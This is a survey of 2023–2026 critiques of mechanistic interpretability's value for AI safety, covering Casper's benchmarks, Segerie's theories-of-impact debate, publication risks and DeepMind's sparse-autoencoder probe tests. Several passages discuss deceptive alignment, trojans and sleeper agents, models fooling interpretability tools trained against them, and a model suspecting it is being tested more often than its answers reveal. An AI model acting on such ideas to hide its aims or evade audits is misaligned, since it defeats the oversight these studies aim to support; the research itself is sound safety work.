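# Critiques of mechanistic interpretability's value for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

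## The safety case for mechanistic interpretability, and Stephen Casper's demand for useful tools

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they compute. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a modern network, so nobody can learn the rules it follows by reading its code. Some interpretability methods explain only part of the mechanism. The Alignment Forum's *Transparency/Interpretability* page gives the example of finding which pixels made an image classifier answer "horse". Mechanistic researchers want to know what the network did with those pixels.

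Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a feature for "God" in a tiny model with 512 neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out one task together, such as the neurons and connections that detect curves in an image network. Features rarely match single neurons. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responded to cats, car hoods and foxes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

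A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for untangling them. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used one to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning that feature up, a kind of intervention called steering, made Claude keep mentioning the bridge. A linear probe is simpler. The researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a message asks for help with a crime, and trains a simple classifier to detect it in the activations. An SAE doesn't require picking a property in advance, but it is hard to train and its features are hard to label, according to a Harvard overview of the methods.

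Safety researchers took an interest in mechanistic interpretability because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is being watched or trained, while having other aims. Developers mostly use black-box methods, which test a model using only its inputs and outputs, and a deceptive model would pass those tests. Its aims might still leave traces in its activations. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview that interpretability is one of a small set of approaches that could expose such problems. The argument is still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses the limits of behavioural testing before it turns to methods.

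### Casper's engineering standard

Casper accepted that argument but still became one of the field's sharpest critics. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, the first of twelve posts, Casper (2023) claimed that interpretability research is "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". Casper called the wording deliberately provocative. The underlying complaint was that thousands of papers had given working engineers very little they could use.

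The sequence's main rule is that nobody should grade different methods on different curves. Casper illustrates it with a parable about a real failure, the Google photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Alice, a gifted mechanistic researcher, traces the neurons involved and publishes a detailed explanation. When a colleague edits the network accordingly, it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but looks at the training data, sees that it contains very few Black people, adds more and retrains. That mostly works. Alice's analysis is the more interesting piece of work, and Bob's is the one to use. (A reader pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.)

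So what would count as a good explanation? For Casper it has to help someone do at least one of three things:

- predict how the model will behave on new and unusual inputs;
- guide edits that change the model's behaviour as intended;
- replace the model, or part of it, with a simpler program that does the same job.

A picture of what activates a neuron might suggest the hypothesis that it detects dogs. Finding that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other images is only weak evidence for this, because a neuron doing something more complicated could show the same correlation. Casper is satisfied only if deleting the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs and leaves everything else intact.

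Casper and colleagues had built a benchmark around the first of these abilities, prediction. They planted twelve trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in an image network. People then tried to pick each trigger out of eight options, using images generated by nine interpretability methods. The best result was 49%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This showed that the images could reveal something about the network, but it was far from a dependable safety check. Trojans matter here because they resemble deceptive alignment, in which something rare also sets off behaviour that ordinary testing will probably miss.

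Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a lack of useful tools need not discredit a research programme, because it can have a clear plan whose other components don't exist yet. Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan, both interpretability researchers, offered Anthropic's work on superposition as an example, since superposition makes it harder to study circuits in realistic language models. Greenblatt conceded that many people were working from a rougher intuition that this kind of work has to help, and that this makes it hard to tell whether the work is on track. Casper wanted applications for a similar reason. As Casper told Filan, people had been promising much the same benefits from basic understanding since about 2017, and a practical test at least shows whether there has been any progress.

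### Four charges against circuits research

The sixth post focused on circuits work done in the name of AI safety, which Casper first accused of cherrypicking. Olah and colleagues' 2017 paper used feature visualisation, which generates the images that most activate a neuron, and its cover shows clear pictures that are easy to name. Casper looked up random visualisations from a deep layer of another image network and found them much less clear. In a 2020 paper on circuits, the same group picked out neurons and connections that looked like a curve detector, without correcting for how many other combinations they could have picked. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that some will seem meaningful by chance.

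Casper also asked why anyone needed the generated images. In a 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary dataset images than from generated ones. A reader replied that generated images can show which aspect of the ordinary images the neuron responds to. Casper accepted the point and admitted to having put flattering examples at the front of papers too, but still wanted tests on tasks.

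Casper also criticized the field's reliance on toy problems. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had reverse-engineered a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People already know how to write a program for that, which makes the network's mechanism far easier to guess. Engineers use deep learning for problems where nobody can write the program, so success on easy cases may not carry over. The papers also did not explain how researchers had chosen the tasks, so readers could not tell whether they had dropped tasks that gave worse results.

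Casper also criticised the field's reliance on experts to come up with explanations by hand. He compared this task to program synthesis, the notoriously hard problem of generating a program that meets a specification. Researchers had stuck to small cases and so avoided the part that would not scale. Casper called automated hypothesis generation the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. One reader thought this too strict, because it would be enough for the human effort to stay constant or to grow with the logarithm of the network's size. That seems right to both methodologists and engineers, but in 2023 nobody had shown such a growth rate either.

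The last charge was that the work had produced no competitive tools. Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2022 that they had made a network more interpretable, citing as evidence that people could more easily form hypotheses about its neurons. Casper objected that an easily formed hypothesis may still be wrong. A search for a subnetwork that performs a task can also mislead, because it may create one that the full network never used. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can "train" a network merely by deleting the parameters that don't help.

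Casper saw merit in the papers. Nanda and colleagues, and an earlier study of curve detectors, had left little doubt about the mechanisms they described. Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence. When they disabled it, performance fell, but only partly. Casper wanted exploratory work to continue but not to make up most of the field's work.

### Two networks to reverse-engineer

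To test whether the methods worked on problems their users had not chosen, Casper trained two small networks on secret rules and challenged readers to recover them. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn spent about 24 working hours on each network before the final tests and write-up.

One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes with about 96% accuracy. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, found that in a layer of 200 neurons, 48 detected resemblance to a particular image of a "1", 31 detected resemblance to its negative, and 121 did nothing. The network answered 1 if either group of detectors responded strongly, and 0 otherwise. Casper's secret rule labeled each image by its distance from that same "1". Images at small or large distances were labeled 1, and those in between were labeled 0.

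The two descriptions are nearly equivalent. For a reference image *c* whose pixels are all 0 or 1, and any image *x*, the distance Σ|*x* − *c*| equals Σ*c* − 2Σ*x*(*c* − ½). The last sum is the similarity score that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found, so ranking images by distance reverses their ranking by similarity. Their rule matched 96.2% of the network's answers. They also used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones recorded on other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and between 93% and 94% of the answers were unchanged. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called their solution a clear win but regretted a hint that had let someone else find the rule without any mechanistic work.

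The other network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1, following a rule that Casper had built from several inequalities and a remainder after division by 8. In a second *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network computed two yes-or-no filters and output 1 only when both were yes. When they tested this account with causal scrubbing, 94.1% of outputs were correct, compared with 98.6% for the untouched network. They did not recover the rule, and argued that nobody could, because the network had mostly memorised the shapes on the grid of inputs and filled in the gaps.

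Casper declared this one solved "with an asterisk" and concluded, pessimistically, that if networks interpolate between examples, they may often contain no neat program for researchers to find. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not see this as a setback for the field, since they had set out to explain the network and had done so.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* later disputed this explanation, arguing that the network does contain a coherent algorithm, in which the first number selects a pattern for a whole row of the grid and the second is compared with cut-off points along it. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 matched 98.7% of the network's answers. A linear probe recovered the first number every time and the second 78% of the time, which would explain why the network makes its mistakes near the cut-offs. The author had not tested the mechanism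 independently, so this explanation is the less secure of the two. Still, two careful analyses reached quite different explanations of a network with only 12,769 possible inputs, so a high match rate evidently does not establish what a network is doing.

Work on small networks is also unfinished. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collects models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain unexplained by the centre's stricter standard, which requires an estimate of a model's error derived from its mechanism. Heimersheim has since expressed concern that the community "vastly overestimates the state of the field".

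Casper's follow-up contest was less of a toy problem. Entrants had to find four trojans in an image network by any method, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page lists two entries that found all four and two more that found three. These entries generated images to reveal the trojans or tested for concepts, and did not trace circuits. The results fit Casper's view that interpretability can be useful, but mechanistic interpretability gets little of the credit.

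### Ten predictions and a charge of safety washing

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published its next SAE paper, Casper listed ten things the paper might do and gave a probability for each. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* records his wording, which is shortened here.

| What the paper would do | Probability | Done? |
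|---|---:|---|
| Have people check whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Use an SAE to strip out abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No |
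| Find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detect anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No |
| Train a model against disturbances to SAE features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper's scoring rule gives a paper 1 − *p* points for doing something he had assigned probability *p*, and −*p* for not doing it. The total is therefore the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities for the ten things add up to 3.74, and Anthropic did three of them, so the score is −0.74. In *EIS XIII* (2024), posted the day the paper came out, Casper concludes from this that the paper "underperformed expectations".

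The arithmetic supports only a mild version of that. The three easy items earned 0.26 points between them. The probabilities for the seven harder ones add up to 1, so Casper expected about one success there and saw none. But if the seven are independent, Casper's probabilities imply about a one-in-three chance of no successes. The total score would also have been the same if Anthropic had done only the three hardest things on the list. The stronger support for the criticism is that Anthropic did none of the things in the table that would have shown an advantage over existing methods.

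One reader suggested that steering already counted as a practical use. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen its edits after seeing which features looked promising, and had not compared those edits with other ways of changing a model. Another reader found highly relevant passages that barely activated the feature for dangerous AI, which suggests that such features may not work well as alarms. A third reader defended Anthropic, noting that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons themselves but could not have tested whether SAEs work on a model of that size.

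In the post, Casper also wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained by "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look safe, than by practical safety. Casper cited broad claims in the paper, a publicity campaign around each release and the lack of peer review. Political consequences had followed, too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British Parliament and the US president that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI's inner workings.

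Commenters replied that the false claim was Andreessen Horowitz's, not Anthropic's. Olah had told *The New York Times* that much remained to be done, and the paper discussed its own limitations. John Carmack and Martin Casado, who were both connected with the letter to the president, later admitted that the claim was false. Casper called the objections "basically fair", but maintained that sweeping statements about interpretable features had contributed to the misconception. Another commenter thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write with hostile readers in mind, though perhaps not worth the effort. Nothing in the exchange established the original accusation, which was about Anthropic's motives, and Casper's reply was much milder.

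### Five tiers of rigour

By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful, and sorted safety-oriented interpretability into five tiers:

| Tier | What researchers have shown | Casper's placements |
|---|---|---|
| Pontification | An interpretation, asserted without a test | A standard Casper considered common in the field |
| Basic science | A prediction from the interpretation that came true | No particular paper named |
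| Streetlight or toy demos | A useful kind of task, under convenient conditions | Golden Gate Claude; removing a known gender bias from a small model; controlling refusals; finding weaknesses in reward models |
| Useful engineering | A real task done better than other techniques manage, or one they can't do | "Barely" reached, by work on the chess program AlphaZero |
| Net safety benefit | A useful tool that reduces risk more than it advances AI | Nothing |

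In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to skilled human players, who improved. Casper thought this was possibly the most impressive interpretability research to date, because it was hard to see how else anyone could have done it. But it did not make a model safer. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, proposed another candidate for the engineering tier, a fine-tuning method inspired by interpretability experiments. Casper was unconvinced because the method drew more on a general idea than on any particular discovery about a mechanism.

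The post included eight new predictions for the next big SAE paper, this time requiring a fair comparison with the baseline, the standard method that a new one has to beat. Casper gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data and no more than 20% to anything else. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that a good result on any one item would probably get its own paper, and that predictions should instead cover the period up to a set date. Casper defended the numbers but called this a good point, and promised not to complain much about a paper that did only one thing but did it really well. A Manifold market had already set a date for the older list, asking whether anyone would accomplish at least eight of the original ten by late May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Anthropic's. The market resolved to no.

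Casper's next instalment, in March 2025, was titled "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) followed within a week. In the discussion of that essay, Casper argued that frontier companies and their allies put more effort into technical alignment than its usefulness justifies, and named interpretability among the areas where people act as if technical solutions would be enough. One commenter denied that alignment researchers believe this. Casper has become less critical of the tools since 2023, but now doubts how much even effective tools would achieve. Casper has not withdrawn the demand for competitive results.

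Others have taken up Casper's demand for useful tools. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods directly, of the general kind he had asked for. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) countered the sceptics by pointing to a fast-growing number of success stories. But in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe growing concern that much of the work has had no practical impact. Like Casper, they blame how researchers evaluate their methods, and they propose judging interpretability by what it enables people to do.

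## Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's case against the theories of impact, and the dispute over publishing

After Casper asked whether interpretability tools worked better than the alternatives, the next prominent critic, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, asked what they were for. A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would reduce risk from AI. Neel Nanda had published a list of 20 for interpretability in 2022, and Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) objected to nearly all of them. Segerie taught AI safety courses and admitted that he had steered too many students into interpretability.

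Nanda's theories overlap a good deal. Sorted by purpose, they and Segerie's main answers look like this:

| Purpose | Nanda's theories | Segerie's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Audits before release; audits for deception; intervening during training; stopping bad training runs | Auditors find faults by testing behaviour, and deception is out of reach |
| Forecasting | Predicting future systems; predicting sudden jumps in ability | The explanations arrive after the discoveries |
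| Better training | Improving human feedback; overseeing each step of training; using interpretability tools in the training target; rewarding models that have short explanations | More direct methods exist, and a model trained against a tool may learn to evade it |
| Changing what people do | Cooperation between developers; evidence about threats; industry norms; regulation; two shifts in research culture | Behavioural tests, outreach and policy work are more direct |
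| Extracting knowledge and automating research | Learning from a model without deploying it; using AIs to interpret other AIs | Networks are too hard to learn from, and AIs that could interpret others would already be dangerous |
| Helping in general | Speeding up other alignment research; the hunch that understanding must be useful | The first depends on the other theories, and researchers' time is limited |

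Segerie's central claim was that people can probably get whatever they want from interpretability more easily some other way. People had found prompts that get around GPT's safeguards without using interpretability. The safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion just measured how close a picture came to a list of forbidden concepts. Segerie also expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would have done so mainly through ordinary prompting.

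This applies Casper's rule about judging all methods by the same standard to goals. It has held up fairly well, since Astral Codex Ten reports that feature-based tools have generally failed to beat simpler methods at jobs such as lie detection. But it is a claim about the tools people had at the time and doesn't show that better ones are impossible. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who read the post to see if it would convince him not to do interpretability, made this point in the comments. He thought much of the post amounted to saying that existing work was unimpressive, and that "we can just do better work".

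### Explanations after the fact

Nanda hoped that researchers could use knowledge of mechanisms like a scientific law, to extrapolate from today's models to future ones. His example was the induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. Induction heads form abruptly during training, and the model gets much better at continuing repeated sequences at the same moment, which shows that models can gain abilities suddenly.

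Segerie replied that researchers could see the jump without looking inside the model. They routinely record a model's error during training, and they can test copying by asking the model to repeat random sequences. Interpretability added only that the heads appeared at the same time. Researchers also noticed grokking before they explained it. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to give correct answers on new ones. Segerie asked for counterexamples, and suggested that anyone curious about future systems should read the latest conference papers.

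Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, strongly disagreed with this way of judging research. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought that alignment researchers reason backwards from the outcome they want too often, and don't look enough for places where they can learn something now. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a more concrete argument. He saw the work as a bet on new "affordances", abilities that other safety techniques could use. For instance, two AIs in a debate might criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments, or a tool might identify what an answer depends on, which would help testers construct cases that make the model fail.

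These are good reasons to have an interpretability field, but weaker reasons for most of the available people to work in it. Segerie's practical complaint was about this concentration of people. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably focusing too much on it.

### Looking for deception

Nanda had suggested that auditors might detect deception by examining random parts of a model, without understanding all of it. Segerie could not see how this would work. An auditor learns nothing about whether the model is deceptive from the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, which chooses the right name in a sentence.

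The more serious problem comes from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, whom Segerie quotes at length. Suppose a model would seize power if it got a safe chance. No such chance comes up in training or testing, so the model has no need to plan for one. Even an auditor who could read every activation perfectly would find no plan, because the model hasn't formed one yet and could do so later, when the chance arrives.

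That is a strong argument against searching for plots, but an audit could still look for the reasoning behind the model's good behaviour. In Hubinger's version, the model behaves well because it reasons that pleasing an overseer is a good general way to gain influence. If so, some trace of that reasoning should be present during the audit, though it would be far harder to recognise than a plan. Hubinger had separately ranked eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached the second level from the bottom.

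Segerie preferred to avoid the need to read models' activations. He gave about a 60% chance that the first dangerous models would have to write out their reasoning to plan anything complicated. Fabien Roger, who had proposed this hypothesis, gave it 20%. How far people can rely on such written reasoning became a separate dispute.

He also warned that training a model against an interpretability tool rewards the model for fooling the tool. Shah answered that any technique for building aligned models gives the model something to fool, and that most could also serve people who only want more capable AI. Shah said Segerie should therefore have called the post "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie had partly conceded this in the post, where he proposed slowing AI down and waiting "a couple of decades" before trying to align it. So on this point he and Shah disagreed mainly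 about whether anyone should be building advanced AI yet. In his reply, Shah didn't address the arguments about forecasting or about plots that don't exist yet.

### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Segerie thought it "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature isn't dangerous in itself. An image network with a feature that responds to guns might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise guns. Similarly, a model can represent lying because it is about to lie or because it has noticed someone else lying.

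The properties that worry people are also combinations of features. A model's situational awareness might consist of knowing the date, its location and what its users need. These are harmless and useful, so removing them would make the model worse. Segerie also doubted that anyone could list all the features, because superposition spreads them over many neurons.

Demski agreed that this version of enumerative safety was a bad idea. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful, and that it was nowhere close. He had more hope for methods that start from a high-level question and don't need a complete account of a model's parts.

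Experiments can solve part of the problem. If researchers switch off a feature for lying and the model stops lying, the feature does more than recognise lies. But they have to run the test in situations where the model would lie, and the list of features was supposed to help find those situations. Such a list might therefore still suggest where to look, even if nobody could use it to certify that a model is safe.

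### Segerie's second thoughts

Around the end of 2024, Segerie went back through the post for LessWrong's annual review and marked how likely each claim was to have been right. He was still happy to have written it. His verdicts on the main claims about usefulness were:

| Claim in 2023 | Chance it was right | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability doesn't predict future systems | Over 90% | It still hadn't done so reliably |
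| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | The name-choosing circuit was still about the most interesting one |
| New researchers should spread out over more topics | Over 90% | Training programmes had begun to do this |
| People overhype the field's results | 70–90% | No significant change |
| Listing features has no clear safety use | 70–90% | Nobody had settled how to tell a dangerous feature from a harmless one |
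| Studying a network's insides teaches people little about the world | 70–90% | The AlphaZero chess work was an exception |
| The best use of interpretability is outreach | 70–90% | Better control and better understanding were now rivals |
| Whatever the goal, other methods are probably better | 30–70% | "Basically right" so far, but perhaps not in future |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | "A little bit too strong" |
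| Listing all the features is infeasible | 30–70% | SAEs had worked surprisingly well |
| Steering is just another kind of prompting or fine-tuning | 30–70% | Overconfident |

The central claim therefore ended up among the uncertain ones, although Segerie could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task. He mentioned one possible candidate, a report from the start-up Sieve that SAEs controlled a model better than the alternatives on a practical task, where prompts often ran to more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Segerie suspected this might still be a toy example.

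Segerie was very surprised by an Anthropic experiment in which a simple linear probe detected sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. He wanted to know whether the probe would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He reworded his claim about deception to say that auditing for it without interpretability was "currently much simpler".

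SAEs changed Segerie's mind about whether researchers could list a model's features, but did much less to change his view of how useful the list would be. If someone trained an SAE on a sleeper agent using only text without the trigger, the SAE would probably contain no feature for the hidden behaviour, and the list would look reassuring. Segerie also cited Casper on how publicity about SAEs had led to false claims that interpretability was solved.

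### Whether to publish

Segerie's original post had argued that successful interpretability research would have large capabilities externalities, meaning unintended contributions to making AI more powerful, and that the world was too uncoordinated for researchers to publish it. This argument was already several months old.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued for eventual secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research and didn't think it was close to any insight that would speed up AI much. He thought secrecy at that stage would only stunt the field. But he expected that a field advanced enough to matter for safety would find major capability improvements before it saved anyone. He wanted the research to be private by then, ideally shared within a network of people at different organisations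 who had promised not to use it to build stronger AI. He thought it was far more urgent to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding how to publish each interpretability result by weighing how much it helps alignment against how much it could help capabilities. Researchers would show risky results to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. Hobbhahn and Chan found that interpretability had contributed to very few advances in AI so far, and that most advances had come from broad insights plus trial and error. This did not reassure them much, because interpretability had not been much use for alignment either, and tools that gave real insight would probably help with both. They also warned that a few big publications would account for most of the effect, so publishing several minor results without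 harm is little evidence that publishing a major one would be safe.

They collected opinions from other researchers, who disagreed widely. Ngo would publish almost everything. Nanda cared more about which projects people chose, and told newcomers to stop worrying, since a first project was very unlikely to produce an accidental breakthrough. Casper pointed out that many techniques that make a network more interpretable also make it perform worse. He thought it was often better not to do work that was too risky to publish. Lucius Bushnaq was the most worried. He suspected that detecting deception would take enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that people who understood that much could probably also build much better models.

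One commenter replying to Soares questioned his picture of how interpretability would succeed. The commenter argued that a small group could keep interpretability secret with moderate drawbacks if it came as one big insight, but that if it came as software, it would need thousands of users to find its faults, as cars and programming libraries did. The commenter would accept AI arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world in which everyone could easily inspect their models. The software picture seems to fit tools such as SAEs and probes better, though it is less clear that it fits the work Bushnaq had in mind.

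### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The standard example of a capabilities externality is a language-model design from December 2022 called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3. Ordinary transformers use attention, which compares each word with the others, so their computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3 instead uses state space models, which carry a running summary forward, so its computation grows slightly faster than the text's length.

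A model that keeps only a running summary of its input has more trouble looking things up. In the associative recall task, a model sees a series of pairs, then the first half of one pair, and must supply the second half. Induction heads do much the same thing in transformers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* documents that H3's designers sketched a small attention model that solves this task and credited the idea to Anthropic's paper on induction heads. The paper introducing a successor, Hyena, acknowledged Anthropic's paper too, along with Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition, which Casper had criticised as a toy problem.

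The *Case Study* predicted that neither design would bring powerful AI much closer, but treated H3 as proof that the risk was real. Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as he knew, none had ended up in the best models. He argued that simple methods with more computing power tend to overtake clever designs. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much, though he added that one lasting advance could have a very large effect.

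State space models have since done better than this exchange would suggest. Mamba, a 2023 design, built on H3, and IBM and Nvidia have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Still, H3's designers demonstrably took only a sketch of how attention solves one task from interpretability, and it is hard to say whether they would have arrived at H3 without it.

The opposing view appeared in the comments on Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*. One commenter argued that good interpretability tools are debugging tools, which always speed up engineering. Another put interpretability's capabilities externalities at "pretty much zero" and asked for one major advance that it had decisively influenced, to which someone offered Hyena. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, likewise doubted that the field had advanced capabilities. Posting on the EA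 Forum as Dan H, he wrote that transparency research had not affected general capabilities so far, which he took as evidence that it favoured safety. He wanted people to settle such questions by measuring whether a method improved safety and whether it also improved general capabilities.

Measurement works well for a finished method but less well for a finding like induction heads, whose effects depend on what others later build with it. Readers of the *Case Study* also disagreed about who would benefit. One argued that alignment is harder than capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so most uses of any new insight will be for capabilities. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve capabilities may add little if there are already many, while a single workable approach to alignment could be worth a great deal.

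Segerie eventually gave up most of his argument. In the review, he put the chance that he had been right to consider useful interpretability too dangerous to publish at less than 10%. He thought even useful SAEs probably wouldn't boost capabilities much, and it seemed easier to him to delete abilities with interpretability than to add them. He was still unsure whether interpretability was already helping capabilities, and wouldn't have been very surprised if it led to a new kind of AI that learned from much less data.

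### What had changed by 2026

The evidence since then supports his original worry more than his retraction, at least for modest improvements. In 2023 he had pointed to a method for speeding up language models that closely resembled the logit lens, an interpretability technique for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its computation. By 2026 there was a literature of this kind. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists more than 200 papers and sorts the applications into alignment, capability and efficiency. One technique it describes compares the activations in neighbouring layers. If they barely differ, the layer is doing little, and engineers can skip it to make the model run faster.

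Zhang and colleagues want more of this because they think making models bigger is running into limits. Peter Barnett, a safety researcher, had similarly predicted in 2023 that developers would look to interpretability for ideas as trial and error on large models got more expensive. The survey doesn't show that the leading companies' best models depend on such techniques, so Hendrycks's demand for a major advance is still fair.

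Potts goes further and credits careful study of transformers with better ways of representing word order, which helped make very long inputs possible. His definition of interpretability includes a lot of informal analysis, much of which a stricter definition would exclude. But he also wrote in 2025 that he had no success story to offer on safety. If he is right about both, interpretability had by then done more for capabilities than for safety, the reverse of what Hendrycks inferred.

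Interpretability could also speed up AI by making it easier to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't put limits on its errors, and that the law requires explanations for decisions such as mortgage assessments. He presents wider use of AI as a benefit of interpretability, though Soares might see it as a drawback.

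The leading companies still publish some of their interpretability research. In 2026 Anthropic published a method for turning Claude's activations into readable English. According to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the method shows that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than its answers reveal. Publishing this was reasonable by Hobbhahn and Chan's criterion, since it bears directly on whether safety tests work and has no obvious use in making models stronger. But in May 2026 the alignment researcher Daniel Tan guessed that the companies hold a good deal of unpublished alignment science. Outsiders can't tell how much of that is interpretability, or whether the companies are withholding it for safety or for commercial advantage.

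## Google DeepMind's negative results with sparse autoencoders, and later tests

By early 2025 interpretability researchers had put a great deal of work into SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs and hoped they would succeed, tested them on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They applied Casper's rule about baselines, reasoning that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already do something useful about as well as the standard method.

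### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect whether a user's prompt asks for help with something harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it included a jailbreak, which is text that tricks a model into answering. The baseline was a linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The team compared it with sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few SAE features or just one.

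The team did not expect SAEs to outperform linear probes on familiar prompts, because probes, unlike SAEs, learn from labelled examples, but it thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe combines thousands of numbers, so it can easily learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that goes with harmful prompts in the training data but not elsewhere. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have features for them. If so, a classifier limited to a few SAE features would use the relevant ones.

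The test went as follows:

1. The team took harmful requests from one public dataset, HarmBench, and harmless ones from another, Alpaca.
2. It added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. It also made innocent prompts out of harmful text, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.
3. It trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, which included four kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of innocent disguise.
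4. It tested them on 1,014 similar prompts, and then on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with two new jailbreaks and two new disguises.

The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features scored nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

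Part of the problem was that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Training a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals barely lowered its score on familiar prompts but lowered it by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost relevant information. Another possible explanation was that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts, in which case better SAEs wouldn't help much. The SAEs may also have missed the right features, or had equally neat features for the spurious patterns. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true, and was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

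SAEs did help expose a flaw in the test data. In an early version of the test, an SAE feature for question marks separated the two datasets very well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. The linear probe would presumably have learned them too, so the SAE helped make the probe's near-perfect score more trustworthy.

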